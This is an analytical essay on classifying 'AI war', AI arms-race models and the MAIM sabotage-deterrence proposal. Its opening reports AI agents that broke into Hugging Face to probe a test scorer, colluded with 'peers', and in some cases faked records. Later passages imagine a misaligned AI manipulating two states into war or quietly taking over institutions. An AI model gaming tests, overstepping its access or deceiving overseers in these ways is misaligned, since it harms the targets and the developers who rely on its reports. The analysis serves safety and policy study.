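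Accounts of the motive differ slightly. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR concluded a month later that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and cared less about stealing answers. Nobody found any sign that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face. But their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks, and joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

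METR's findings deserve a fair amount of trust, with some reservations. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact the report. They had far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI systems that were often unreliable. About 7% of the agents whose records they studied had faked some entries, though as far as anyone could tell, only in small tests.

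The attack meets none of the four definitions. It was not a war fought with AI or over AI, because no government or armed group was fighting another. It was not a war among AI systems either, because the agents mostly cooperated and their occasional conflicts were over shared work.

A war between humans and AI is the nearest fit. The agents were organised, acted against people's interests, and kept finding new routes when something blocked them. It is debatable whether they had aims that nobody gave them. OpenAI had set them the goal of passing the test, but had not asked them to deceive the scorer or raid another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It is also unclear how the agents would have responded to a direct order to stop. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of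 whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

This case clearly fails the condition of physical force. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that anyone was hurt or any machine was damaged. Rid and Stone could agree that it was not an act of war, since Stone also thinks such an act must have violent effects. Rid's category of espionage fits quite well, except that the spying was not done on anyone else's behalf.

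That offers little comfort. The missing element was violence, and the target held data. The attack is evidence that AI systems can organise on a large scale against the wishes of the people who run them, which is one requirement for a war between humans and AI. It is much weaker evidence that they would want to fight such a war.

### Takeover, manipulation and accident

Suppose that over twenty years a group of misaligned AI systems comes to manage most companies, advise most ministers and write most of the news. People still vote, but the systems decide what happens, and by the time anyone objects, no institution can remove them. This is a loss-of-control catastrophe with the same parties and aims as a war between humans and AI, but it meets none of the definitions of war because neither side has used physical force.

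A definition of "war" that covered any contest one side wins against the other's will would include lost elections and hostile company takeovers, making it too broad to be useful. An AI takeover backed by threats is closer to war. If AI systems controlled enough weapons that governments surrendered at once, the threat of force would have decided the outcome without any fighting. Germany took Austria in 1938 in much this way, and historians usually call that an annexation. "Annexation" or "takeover" would also fit the AI case.

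Manipulation is a harder case. Suppose a misaligned AI advises the defence ministries of two rival states. It exaggerates to each how ready the other is to attack, and they go to war. Missiles destroy the only laboratory building a competitor to the AI, and both governments, desperate to win, give the AI more control over their forces. Some people who expect an AGI takeover think it would look more like this than like an open contest between humanity and machines. They expect that there would be people on every side and that the danger would never be obvious to everyone.

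This is a war fought with AI if AI systems handle at least half of one side's attacks. It is also a war over AI if one government would not have fought except to destroy the laboratory. It is not a war between humans and AI, because people use no force against the system and don't know it is their opponent. It is unclear how Carayannis and Draper's distinction applies, because the states are fighting for themselves but the AI gains from the war.

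An arms dealer who lobbies for a war and profits from it isn't one of the belligerents, and there is no obvious reason to treat an AI that causes a war differently. The AI could become a party to the war, however, by secretly launching some of the missiles itself. Rid held that every act of war is eventually attributed to someone, while Stone thought that a party could pursue hidden political goals through covert force. Stone's view is the safer one here, because the two governments might never find out about the AI's launches, and then even a precise definition would not help them much in deciding whether it was a party.

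The governments might treat the conflict as an ordinary war, sign a peace treaty, and leave the AI in charge of their forces. This could cause both a war catastrophe and a loss-of-control catastrophe.

In Clarke and Whittlestone's example of an accident, automated border patrols fire on each other by mistake. If forty soldiers die before officers shut the patrols down, the death toll is far too low for a war. If the patrols are much larger and 3,000 people die in an hour, the violence is enough for a war fought with AI, and AI systems did all the fighting. But nobody chose the aims, so, as under Clausewitz's definition, it is not a war unless a government decides to fight on.

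The definition would still count an automatic nuclear exchange set off by a faulty warning as a war fought with AI, assuming that AI ran the retaliation system. Few people would accept that an exchange that killed a hundred million people was not a war just because no leader had made a decision that day. A government that builds a system to retaliate automatically has chosen in advance to use force under certain conditions, so the retaliation carries out an aim that people gave it. The border incident doesn't count because the patrols had no orders to attack anyone who was staying on their own side. Martin's "war" category would also include the nuclear case, as an unintended escalation.

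### Ambiguous and vague

A term is ambiguous if it has several separate meanings, and vague if a single meaning has borderline cases. "AI war" is both. It is ambiguous because it can mean a war over AI or a war between humans and AI, and knowing more about a conflict wouldn't tell you which one a speaker meant. It is vague because there is no sharp line between each kind of AI war and other events, such as a skirmish, a burglary or a war that made only minor use of AI.

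The four narrower terms remove almost all of the ambiguity. A conflict can still fit more than one of them, as the manipulated war does, but calling a conflict both a war fought with AI and a war over AI makes two clear claims.

These definitions remove only some of the vagueness, and they rely on arbitrary cutoffs. A threshold of 1,000 deaths gives a definite answer but puts conflicts with 999 and 1,001 deaths in different categories. The requirement that AI contribute to half of one side's attacks is just as arbitrary and harder to check. It would be difficult to apply even to the Iran war, because Central Command has not named its tools. Maas and colleagues faced the same problem with "global catastrophe", which they define as an event that kills at least one million people across several regions within a few years. They admit that any such number is open to challenge but use one anyway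 because military AI could produce borderline cases, which seems reasonable.

The word "AI" is also vague, and a death count doesn't make it more precise. Maas and colleagues point out that weapons have long varied from automatic to autonomous. Torpedoes in the Second World War already steered themselves towards the sound of a ship. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American military planned its logistics with an AI program that the Pentagon's research agency claimed had paid back thirty years of spending on AI. The Gulf War doesn't count as a war fought with AI, because the program planned the movement of supplies rather than an attack. The torpedoes are harder to exclude, because that would require a definition of AI, which would have borderline cases of its own.

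The remaining vagueness matters less than the ambiguity, which can lead people to choose the wrong remedy. A conflict that could decide whether humanity keeps control of AI, or kill hundreds of millions of people, would be so far above the thresholds that nobody would need to argue about where they lie.

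## Whether an AI arms race raises or lowers the risk

Rivals in an arms race build weapons but don't have to use them, so an arms race is not a war. A race to build powerful AI could still end in catastrophe, through either war or loss of control over the AI. Some people think racing is the best way to avoid both outcomes.

### What makes a race an arms race

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes an arms race as a process in which a state develops weapons to become stronger relative to an adversary, and the adversary then has to develop weapons too, just to keep its position. So a competition is an arms race if the rivals want a military advantage and each arms because the other does. Two companies competing for customers aren't in an arms race, because they don't want a military advantage. Neither is a state that buys drones to fight rebels, because it isn't responding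 to a rival's drones.

A lot of competition over AI is not an arms race. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American policy of keeping a general technological lead over China. A country that spreads AI through its economy faster than others may become richer and eventually stronger, but that alone is not an arms race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define a race more narrowly. A state races to AGI if its main goal in AI development is to get there before anyone else. They argue that a race needs a finish line, which is why people don't talk about a GDP race, and that the finish line here is a decisive advantage. Most earlier arms races had no finish line, since a navy could always build another battleship. "AI arms race" can therefore mean an open-ended competition in drones and targeting software, or a race to build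 a system that would settle the competition for good. The second kind is more dangerous because a state that thinks coming second would be fatal will accept much larger risks to come first.

### Whether the United States and China are racing

American officials talk as if they are in a race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government's 2025 AI plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, when others were calling for a slowdown.

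AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the idea of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no support for it in China's public statements or in public evidence about its investment and concentration of resources.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) largely agree with him. They say some people who tell the story probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have something to gain. OpenAI, for example, has argued that certain copyright rules would hurt America's chances against China.

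The story of an arms race could also be self-fulfilling. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States is racing for a decisive advantage over them, they may feel forced to race as well. American hawks could then cite China's programme as proof that they had been right.

Other signs suggest the two states were not in a full race. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing many leading models for anyone to download. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government serious about winning would be unlikely to do that.

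The evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh is thinner. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, but this does not show that China has a programme to build it. A better objection is that he relies on public evidence, which a secret programme would try not to leave. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a project of this size would be very hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity. The lack of visible signs is therefore some evidence that no such programme exists.

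His argument also covers only China, and the United States could be racing even if China isn't. US export controls, loosened or not, are partly an attempt to slow a competitor. AI companies are clearly racing each other. But as of October 2026, the two governments do not seem to have begun a full arms race to build superintelligence.

### A model of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model that later writers still use. They call it a model of an arms race, although the teams in it could equally be companies.

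Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

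A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning safely is worth 1. If a rival wins safely, the result is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while with an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both teams know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0, and B can win by setting its safety level just below 0.5. Winning that way is worth almost 0.5 to B, while losing to A is worth half of 0.8, or 0.4. B will therefore choose the lower safety level and win.

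To prevent this, A has to lower its own safety first. If A lowers it to 0.6, its score rises to 0.2, and B can win only with a safety level below 0.3. Winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.3 to B, while losing is worth 0.3 (half of 0.6), so B no longer gains by undercutting A. A wins with a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. B never builds anything, but A lowered its safety because B was willing to take risks.

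In general, when the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to 1. Here that is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If enmity stays at 0.5 but A's lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster is 80%. At that enmity, A can choose complete safety if its lead is 0.5 or more.

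To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than corner-cutting, and it always makes the race safer. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
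|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes every race in the table more dangerous. Adding teams does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high. Extra teams can then lower the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

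Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't cut corners just when that would decide the race. But more knowledge sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 56% to 42% when teams that knew only their own capabilities learn each other's. Secrecy also makes it harder to build trust, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, so the model isn't a general argument for it.

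Teams can also reduce the danger by agreeing to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to give away part of its winnings if it wins. Suppose A and B each pledge half to causes they value somewhat less than their own profits, so that giving money away is 40% as bad for them as losing it in a disaster. They then have less to lose from coming second, so their effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and the chance of disaster in the example falls from 40% to 4%. The pledge has a commitment problem, however, since the winner might become powerful enough to ignore it.

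The model is crude because each team makes only one decision and knows exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has a newer model in which two firms can change speed at any time, and disaster becomes possible once the leading system outpaces safety research. The firms are more likely to hold back if the danger is greater, if safety research is faster, or if they care more about the future. But both may still race when safety research is almost as fast as the fastest possible development.

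### The case for racing

The models don't show that a particular country should stay out of a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large enough lead brings complete safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a similar argument for an American sprint in June 2024.

People who want to race usually assume that AGI is close, that it will give a decisive advantage to whoever controls it first, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. To conclude that racing would make a catastrophe less likely, they rely on some combination of three further premises:

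- A careful leader can spend part of its lead on safety.
- A worse regime would win if the careful country held back.
- Faster progress reduces uncertainty about what AI can do and who is stronger.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a race has three dangers of its own. The United States could lose. The race could cause a war, because it would hide the true balance of power, make each side fear that the balance was about to shift, and encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions. And people could lose control of the AI that the winner builds. Defeat alone would not be a catastrophe of either kind, though it might leave the loser at the winner's mercy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who co-wrote this paper with Rendall, also wrote the 2025 paper against racing, so the two papers are not independent.

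### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could give up part of its lead to do extra work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) at the most dangerous moment, when AI has started to speed up its own development. It could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

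Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States could keep such a lead. A rival that sees it is about to lose has a reason to attack American data centres. It might hold off if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and there would be no lead to use. The rival could also steal the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, while stopping a determined major power takes level 5.

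Racing also uses up the time the lead was supposed to provide. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability before stronger ones replace them. Much of safety research consists of tests that show when a system is too dangerous to build or release, and these tests are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails one.

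The winner of an AI arms race also might not want to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to pursue "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

The best reply from supporters of racing is that someone will be in front, and only a team with a comfortable lead can pause without being overtaken. A single national project could also impose safeguards on all its researchers and keep dangerous models away from terrorists. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) oppose such a project, but they rate the risk of misuse as low under an American national project and high under today's lightly regulated competition.

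They rate the project's other risks as high, including war, loss of control and a permanent authoritarian regime. They also list seven things it would have to get right, from keeping its lead to avoiding a power grab at home. If each had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of all seven succeeding would be only 48%. The real chances are unknown, and not every failure would be a catastrophe, but the project depends on many things going well.

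A lead is valuable to a country that already has one, but racing may not create or widen a lead. If A and B from the example both work harder and each gains 0.2 in capability, A's lead is still 0.3 and the chance of disaster is still 40%.

### Keeping a worse regime from winning

Aschenbrenner fears that an authoritarian state could use superintelligence to make its rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable but, like Katzke and Futerman, point out that an American victory could have a similar result. If a few officials or executives controlled a system that could defeat any foreign army, they could probably overpower their own country's institutions too. A race makes this more likely because they would build the system quickly and in secret, with little public oversight.

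Supporters of racing can answer that a democracy with courts and elections is still a better bet than a one-party state. That is probably true at the start of the race, but the AI system might weaken those courts and elections.

Katzke and Futerman give a good example for the other side. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds one, which will lead either to a loss of control or to Chinese dominance. If American leaders consider those two outcomes equally bad, they should build one.

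The answer can change for someone who thinks losing control would be worse than Chinese dominance. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control of whatever it built. If the United States holds back, the chance of a loss of control is 2% and the chance of Chinese dominance is 18%. If it builds, the chance of a loss of control is 10%. Holding back is then the better choice for anyone who thinks losing control is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. Someone who equates losing control with human extinction might well think it is that much worse.

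But suppose China would be much more careless, with a 50% chance of losing control. If the United States holds back, there is then a 10% chance of a loss of control, the same as if it builds, plus a 10% chance of Chinese dominance. The United States should therefore build, however bad it thinks a loss of control would be. The case for racing is strongest if the rival is much more reckless, so its supporters need evidence of that as well as evidence that the rival's government is worse.

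The example also treats China's 20% as fixed, but it may depend on what the United States does. If American restraint brought it below 10%, holding back would be the better choice even for leaders who thought the two outcomes equally bad. The example leaves out the chance of war, which racing would probably raise.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether coming second would be fatal. A decisive advantage might require a system many generations ahead of the rival's, and a country that is slightly behind can copy or steal what it lacks. Supporters of racing reply that AI could soon improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes a huge one. That is possible, but an AI improving that quickly would also be very hard to control, and a country that lost control of its AI would have no advantage.

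### Whether faster progress reduces uncertainty

The political scientist Sarah Kreps published an essay called "Racing toward clarity" in a 2025 collection from the research organisation RAND. According to its subtitle, faster AGI development "could enhance strategic stability". Rendall and colleagues cite it for the idea that AGI might make wars caused by misperception and miscalculation less common.

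In Fearon's model, disagreement about who is stronger can lead to war. Rivals are especially likely to disagree while nobody knows what AGI can do. If that period is short, they have less time to misjudge each other's strength and start a war.

However, a race may not produce shared knowledge. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A race also gives each side a reason to hide its progress. Even perfect information would not solve a commitment problem, and it could cause a war if it showed that one side would soon be far stronger.

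A second, stronger version of the argument is about safety. Researchers can't fully understand the dangers of advanced AI by studying weak systems, and more capable AI could do some of the safety research itself. The attack on Hugging Face fits this argument, because researchers probably couldn't have learned the same lessons from much weaker agents.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that safety research may depend on progress at the frontier. But safety researchers need time to use what they learn before the next system arrives, and a race shortens that time. Better AI also does little to speed up legislation or a treaty between China and the United States, so a warning is much less useful if it comes only a month before the danger.

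### Whether both sides could hold back

Racers may accept most of these objections and still think that restraint is naive, because the rival will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum analyse this with a table of payoffs. In the racers' version, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

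Katzke and Futerman then change three of the numbers. A race is more dangerous than racers admit, so each side gets 1 if both race. A decisive advantage is uncertain, so a lone racer gets 3. Cooperation reduces the danger and has benefits of its own, so each side gets 5 if both hold back. A side now gains by racing only if the other races. They think the real situation is like this and call it a trust dilemma.

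With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, so the exact fraction means little. But the more both sides gain from mutual restraint, the less they have to trust each other, and inspections don't have to be perfect.

The conclusion depends heavily on the third change. Without it, a country gets 3 whether or not it races when its rival holds back, and does better by racing when its rival races, so racing is never the worse choice. Restraint is the better choice only if cooperation is worth much more than winning the race, and leaders won't believe that unless they take the danger seriously.

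*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which a player who always chooses unsafe development and wins the race may lose everything in a setback. If players must be either always safe or always unsafe, everyone being unsafe is the only stable outcome when the chance of that setback is below about 52%. Between 52% and 92%, everyone being safe is also stable, and above 92% it is the only stable outcome. These thresholds apply only to this game, but leaders who think the danger is small could likewise see a prisoner's dilemma where Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma.

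Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They think no real rival is like that, and China's behaviour so far supports their view. For now, an American sprint seems more likely to raise than to lower the risks of catastrophe from both war and loss of control. Proof of a secret and reckless Chinese programme would make the arguments for and against a sprint much more evenly balanced, at least for the risk of losing control.

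Countries in an AI arms race could still share safety research, because nobody gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries could share solutions to the alignment problem in the same way.

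## Attacking or threatening a rival's AI projects

A state that fears a rival's AI project could wreck it, or threaten to, instead of trying to stay ahead of it. This idea has nuclear precedents. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall both cases in *Superintelligence Strategy* and expect some leaders to think about AI in the same way.

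The claim that force could prevent a catastrophe rests on four premises:

- The project is dangerous, either because its developers could lose control of the AI or because success would give them a decisive advantage.
- Rivals can see the project and tell how far it has got.
- They can disable it, or delay it long enough to matter.
- The target won't respond with a war that is worse than whatever the attack prevented.

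A threat can stop a rival's project without an attack, but it depends on these premises too, because a rival that thinks an attack would fail, or would never come, has little reason to stop.

The two dangers in the first premise, loss of control and decisive advantage, call for different responses. A state that is about to lose control of its AI has as much reason to stop the project as its rivals have to want it stopped, so good evidence of the danger might persuade it without any threat. But evidence that the project will bring a decisive advantage only makes the state keener to finish it.

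### How a coming shift in power can cause a war

Fearon's commitment problem explains why a state might attack before a rival's project succeeds. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100 in each of four periods. The declining side would win a war with probability 0.4 now but only 0.1 from the second period on, when its rival will have powerful AI. The winner of a war keeps the prize for all remaining periods, and fighting reduces the declining side's payoff by 15.

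War now is worth 0.4 × 400 − 15 = 145 to the declining side. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize, 100, in the first period. After that, the stronger rival concedes only what the declining side could get by fighting, which is 0.1 × 300 − 15 = 15. Peace is worth at most 115, so the declining side attacks.

Both sides would do better than in a war if the rival handed over 40 in every period. The declining side would get 160, and the rival would keep 240, which is what it would win on average in a war, while avoiding the war's losses. But once the rival is stronger, it has no reason to keep handing over the 40. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think preventive war is most plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries.

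The example assumes that both sides know all the numbers, care about later periods as much as the first, and cannot make binding promises. It also assumes that a war settles the dispute for good, that the rival can't offer more than 100 at the start, and that the shift in power is large, certain and impossible to stop without a war. The result changes if some of these assumptions do:

- **A smaller shift.** If the declining side's chance of winning falls only to 0.3, peace could be worth as much as 175, and it has no reason to attack. The tipping point is 0.2.
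- **An uncertain shift.** If the project fails, the odds stay at 0.4, and the declining side can later get 0.4 × 300 − 15 = 105. It should then attack only if it thinks the project is more than two-thirds likely to succeed.
- **A costlier war.** If war costs the declining side more than 60, it does better to take the first period's prize, even if it gets nothing afterwards.

Sabotage looks attractive in this model. If the declining side could keep the odds at 0.4 without a war, peace could be worth 205. Even an attempt with a 40% chance of success would be better than war, as long as it took few resources and didn't provoke one.

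### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues build a theory of deterrence on this possibility. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project, so it has little reason to try. The rivals could respond with increasing force:

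1. They spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. They secretly spoil the training of a model, for example by tampering with its data or making chips fail more often.
3. They openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. They bomb those data centres or power plants.
5. They attack many data centres at once, or threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

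Hendrycks and colleagues think an AI project could not protect itself well enough from attack. Data centres above ground are defenceless against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it.

"Superintelligence Strategy" presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a description of where the major powers already stand, but it also recommends that states get better at sabotaging AI projects by cyberattack so that they won't have to use missiles. It calls physical strikes "likely unnecessary".

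Hendrycks and colleagues also want to stop sabotage from turning into war. They propose that states agree in advance on what each step of the escalation ladder means, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections to check whether a data centre is being used to pursue superintelligence or to run a chatbot. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope to make it more stable through verification and switches that let several states jointly turn off a project.

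If MAIM worked, it could reduce the risk of both kinds of catastrophe. It would delay superintelligence, giving researchers more time to learn how to control it, and discourage the bids for dominance that might start a war. It would not require states to trust each other or sign an agreement.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect, however, because a state caught building superintelligence can expect to lose a data centre, which it may be able to replace, rather than the cities it could expect to lose after launching a nuclear attack. That risk might be worth taking if superintelligence would bring world dominance.

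### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

The fear of a decisive advantage is largely a fear that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that could find every mobile missile launcher, make the oceans "transparent" so that submarines can't hide, or run a missile defence that nothing can get through. A country with such a system could attack a nuclear-armed rival without fear of retaliation.

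In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that this is unlikely. He says nuclear weapons are revolutionary because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half as many people as South Korea, and the United States has thousands more warheads than it does. Yet the United States can't safely invade North Korea and hasn't been able to make it give up its weapons.

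To cancel this effect, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons at the same time, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If it needed a thousand things to go right, each with an independent 99.9% chance, the chance of complete success would be only 37%. The target could use decoys to make success even less likely. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds.

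A cyberattack might disable the enemy's communications, but probably only for a while. States can also disconnect nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now. A state facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country. Fearon points out that drugs cross borders despite great efforts to stop them.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence will sometimes lose in war, because opponents learn to be unpredictable. Fearon gives the example of a general who picks a line of attack by tossing a coin in private. No AI could know the result before the order goes out.

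Fearon concludes that a decisive AI advantage isn't likely enough to justify preemptive attacks. His argument also implies that an attack would risk nuclear retaliation, because nuclear weapons that can survive anything AI makes possible would also survive an attack on the target's data centres.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident, and say that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon sees the danger in this reasoning. If AI could do anything that the laws of physics allow, no defence would be any use, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI work everywhere at once, including one's own, since nobody could trust any government with such powers. Nobody can say exactly where AI's limits are, but arguments that assume there are none don't help a government choose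 between policies.

States could also blunder into war while defending themselves against an AI advantage that never comes. To keep its deterrent safe, a worried state might hide nuclear devices abroad, or program missiles so that no one can redirect them after launch. Fearon acknowledges that such countermeasures would themselves be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis.

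None of this bears much on the risk of losing control. Fearon writes that he has no considered view on AI systems that are themselves a threat to security. An AI that can't find every submarine could still be too dangerous to build. The best argument for stopping a project by force therefore seems to be that its makers could lose control of the AI. Unfortunately, leaders are probably more used to going to war over the balance of power.

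### Whether rivals could see the danger

Katzke and Futerman argue that a project to build superintelligence would be hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single undiscovered flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise predicts that American projects won't be secure enough to stop China from tracking their technical progress.

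But a state can watch a project closely and still misjudge it. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, Chinese intelligence could report an American breakthrough in full without anyone acting on it.

False alarms are the opposite problem. Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst, co-wrote a critique of MAIM with his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he finds it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's AI reliable enough to justify starting a war. One reason is that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A nuclear test is a clear event, but an AI system that does 60% of a company's research may look much like one that does 50%.

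Even a developer can miss what its own systems are doing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took eight days to notice suspicious activity on its systems. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less than the developer. A rival might find a model's general ability easier to measure than its behaviour, but a loss of control could begin with behaviour that the developer fails to notice.

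The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to conceal their progress. In an ordinary arms race, states often exaggerate their strength. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, repeats the story that the Soviet Union made its air force look bigger by flying the same planes over a parade more than once. Under MAIM, looking strong could get a state's project attacked, so the state would do better to look weak. Its rivals would know this, so they might not believe it was behind even when it was.

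Barnett and Scher think the standoff would also be hard to sustain because security at AI projects has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. They think rivals can probably see and disrupt large projects today, but warn that this could change if researchers learned to train dangerous systems with far fewer chips, which would leave rivals much less to look for.

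### Whether an attack could disable a project

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is relatively easy. Training a large model is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so an attacker could hide a lot of damage among the ordinary failures. This helps an attacker who wants to slow a project without starting a fight, but it does little for deterrence. Developers who blame their own software for a failed training run will not feel threatened. To deter them, the attacker has to let them know the failure was sabotage, which gives up most of the benefit of secrecy.

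Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They cite conflicting views from Hendrycks and colleagues, the three RAND analysts, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher also work. Abecassis tried to identify the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

Mazarr doubts that missiles would do better. He says neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker may not need to hit that many. If a project depends on one enormous data centre, a few missiles might stop it for some time, unless the work can move to other sites. An attack also leaves the researchers alive and their methods intact, and there may be copies of the model elsewhere.

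Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf show that a medium-sized power's weapons can reach large commercial data centres, and that at least one government was willing to attack them. This is some evidence for the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that such buildings are hard to protect.

Iran's strikes on data centres are weak evidence for the rest of the theory. Iran was already at war and doesn't seem to have been trying to stop an AI project, so the strikes can't show whether an attack would stop one. Neither host country has nuclear weapons, so the strikes also can't show how a nuclear-armed country would respond, as the United States might have to if China fired a missile at a data centre in Texas.

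### Whether the target would escalate

China and the United States lead in AI development, and both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. The work they cite includes an essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney called "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

But Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, just as the United States risked it over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think this would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also worry that a race would make an existing dispute, such as the one over Taiwan, more likely to end in war.

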